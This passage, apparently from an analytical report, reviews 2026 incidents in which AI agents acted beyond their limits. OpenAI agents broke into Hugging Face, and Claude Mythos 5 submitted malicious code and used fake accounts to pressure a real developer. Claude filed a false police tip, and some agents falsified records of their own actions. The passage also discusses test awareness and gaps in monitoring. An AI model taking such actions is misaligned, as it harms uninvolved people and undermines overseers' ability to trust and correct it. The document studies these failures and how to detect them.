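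There is less evidence that OpenAI's later models behave better. In a new version of the test, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and tools. This shows how much the missing safeguards could have helped, not that a later model is more trustworthy. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly because the model still went beyond its assigned tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, which it released, OpenAI monitored complete records of the model's work and introduced an alignment check that could block its use inside the company.

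### Claude Mythos 5 in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute was also testing models' hacking skills in July, with internet access on and Claude Mythos 5's usual safeguards off. It ran one challenge 122 times with several models. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute's finding that agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations, spread across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer who ran it.

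The developer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute detected the actions on July 28 and has since searched about 40,000 transcripts of older tests for similar behavior. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it is adding real-time monitoring and finer control over network access to its tests. Until it adds those protections, the final safeguard is someone like this developer, who never agreed to take part in a test.

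*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario to find the cause. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. But when the researchers asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so teaching it this would probably not have been enough.

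Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which is the most direct evidence from any of these incidents that later models behave better. But they also said more often that they were being tested. Suppose, hypothetically, that an older model never suspects a test and attacks in 20 percent of replays, while a newer one attacks in only 5 percent. If the newer model recognizes the test three times out of four and always behaves well when it does, it still attacks in 20 percent of the remaining cases, so it would be no safer than the older model in real use.

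Recognizing a test could also make a model more likely to attack, because it has less reason to hold back if it thinks its target is imaginary. Anthropic found four cases in which Claude broke into real systems after testers told it that it was in a simulation. If newer models attack less even though they believe nobody can get hurt, the raw numbers understate their restraint. Researchers could compare the runs in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't, but a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

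### Claude on real websites

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had acted in unintended ways on other people's websites. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data, and got around limits on its own tool for reading web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found the cases itself and judged that they had done very little harm.

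The agents had live internet access, and in these cases nothing stopped them before they acted. Anthropic attributes most of the behavior to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. OpenAI's agents did the same when they faced impossible tasks. If both companies reward models for finishing difficult work, that training may be causing the fault in both.

Anthropic informed the agencies and the White House, suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and began to change how it trains Claude. It did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names is reasonable, but outsiders therefore can't check Anthropic's view that the harm was minimal.

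The case with the clearest dates began on July 18, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up sample tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the site's tip form, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

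The tip was marked as spam, so investigators never received it. The police first heard about it from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days after Claude sent it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). Marking the tip as spam kept it from wasting a detective's time, but also meant that no detective could notice it and complain. Probably only Anthropic could then have discovered the mistake.

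Anthropic has since added a real-time classifier, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But the agent in the Philadelphia case was supposed to be on the internet and was not trying to escape, so the classifier would probably not have flagged it. Preventing a repeat depends more on the changes to training, and whether those work will become clear only as later models use real websites again.

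### Two ways to read the record

On an optimistic reading, error correction worked. As far as anyone knows, none of these incidents did irreversible harm. The organizations published what went wrong and changed how they work, at considerable expense in OpenAI's case. Many of the worst actions happened in tests where the usual safeguards were deliberately off, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that those safeguards make a large difference. The incidents also gave developers the kind of practice that Paul Christiano hoped they would get before the stakes became too high.

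The pessimistic reading is based on what limited the harm. At Hugging Face, many of the agents stopped for unknown reasons. In the British test, a developer rejected the malicious code. The false tip got no further than a spam folder. OpenAI, the institute and Anthropic had not planned any of these as safeguards and cannot count on them next time.

The agents' goals were also fairly harmless, since most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. An agent trying to copy itself elsewhere or sabotage OpenAI's research would have had the same weeks to do it. Some of the agents learned to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications of this kind in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined.

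Both readings are partly right, because they concern different stages of error correction. OpenAI began to contain the problem within hours of understanding what was happening, but it reached that understanding nearly eight weeks after its staff first saw agents on the internet without permission. The correction model in the previous section measures repair time from the first sign of trouble, so it includes those weeks. The record is therefore good evidence that developers can repair a failure they recognize, but it gives little reason to expect that they will recognize one in time.

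### Why there is no detection rate

Nobody knows what share of failures developers catch, because nobody knows how many happened. A list of four known serious incidents is consistent with a detection rate of 100 percent, if developers missed none, or 10 percent, if they missed 36.

Anthropic's search of its own records shows how a list of known incidents can be misleading. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and announced on July 30 that Claude had broken into real systems three times. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR and found a fourth break-in, from January.

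In July, Anthropic would have had no way to tell that its search was incomplete. By the end of August, it knew that the search had found three of four incidents. Even if those four were a random sample of all incidents, which they are not, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate would run from 19 to 99 percent.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. This makes it much less likely that Anthropic has missed another incident of the same kind. But the first scan would have excluded any incident that left no sign of internet access, and Claude might overlook the same things in each search. The search also depends on the transcripts being complete and accurate. In the OpenAI case, the data the investigators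 received lacked a small part of the agents' communication.

Developers could measure detection more directly by staging failures and counting how many their monitors catch. OpenAI plans something similar, with automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work. If the monitors caught 95 of 100 staged failures, OpenAI would have a 95% detection rate for the kinds of failure it had thought to stage. The rate in real incidents could be lower, since the agents in July did things OpenAI had not anticipated.

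The growing number of reported incidents does not show that models are behaving worse. Three organizations began searching old records within a few weeks of one another, which would increase the number of reports even if models' behavior had not changed.

### Do warnings lead to action?

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agreed in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and added that it might be the last one people get. Such a warning is valuable only if institutions respond to it.

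Both companies responded by pausing some training. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks and was the first time it had paused development work over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic also moved teams to security work, and those teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Without the warning, Anthropic might not have searched its records, and the January break-in could still be unknown.

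OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* also calls on California to require developers to monitor their most advanced models during training and evaluation, which OpenAI had failed to do in July. Such a law would apply even to companies that have not yet had an incident.

It is hard to say how much of this the break-in caused. OpenAI told reporters the new measures were not simply a reaction to it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The test results that led OpenAI to rewrite its safety framework arrived in the same weeks and might have led to some of the same changes without the break-in.

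OpenAI did much less about the earlier warnings, when agents had already misused the same shared service to exchange messages and reach the internet. By July 5, its staff knew that agents had taken over the service. They fixed the weakness they had found and resumed testing two days later. Two weeks after that, when a victim had gone public, OpenAI stopped the tests and redirected staff across the company. This is only one case, but it suggests that companies react more strongly to visible harm than to evidence of danger. If that is the usual pattern, they will underreact to the failures that matter most, such as a model that quietly sabotages research without an obvious victim.

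Outside investigators could make companies take the less visible warnings seriously, provided they have enough access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. Their work did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's planned repairs, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. They also acknowledged that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators. A commenter on the report's forum version wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if companies refuse.

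METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs taught a model to misbehave and whether the developer's repairs would reliably remove the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks, so a company that paused for as long could be training its next model before outsiders knew whether the repairs had worked.
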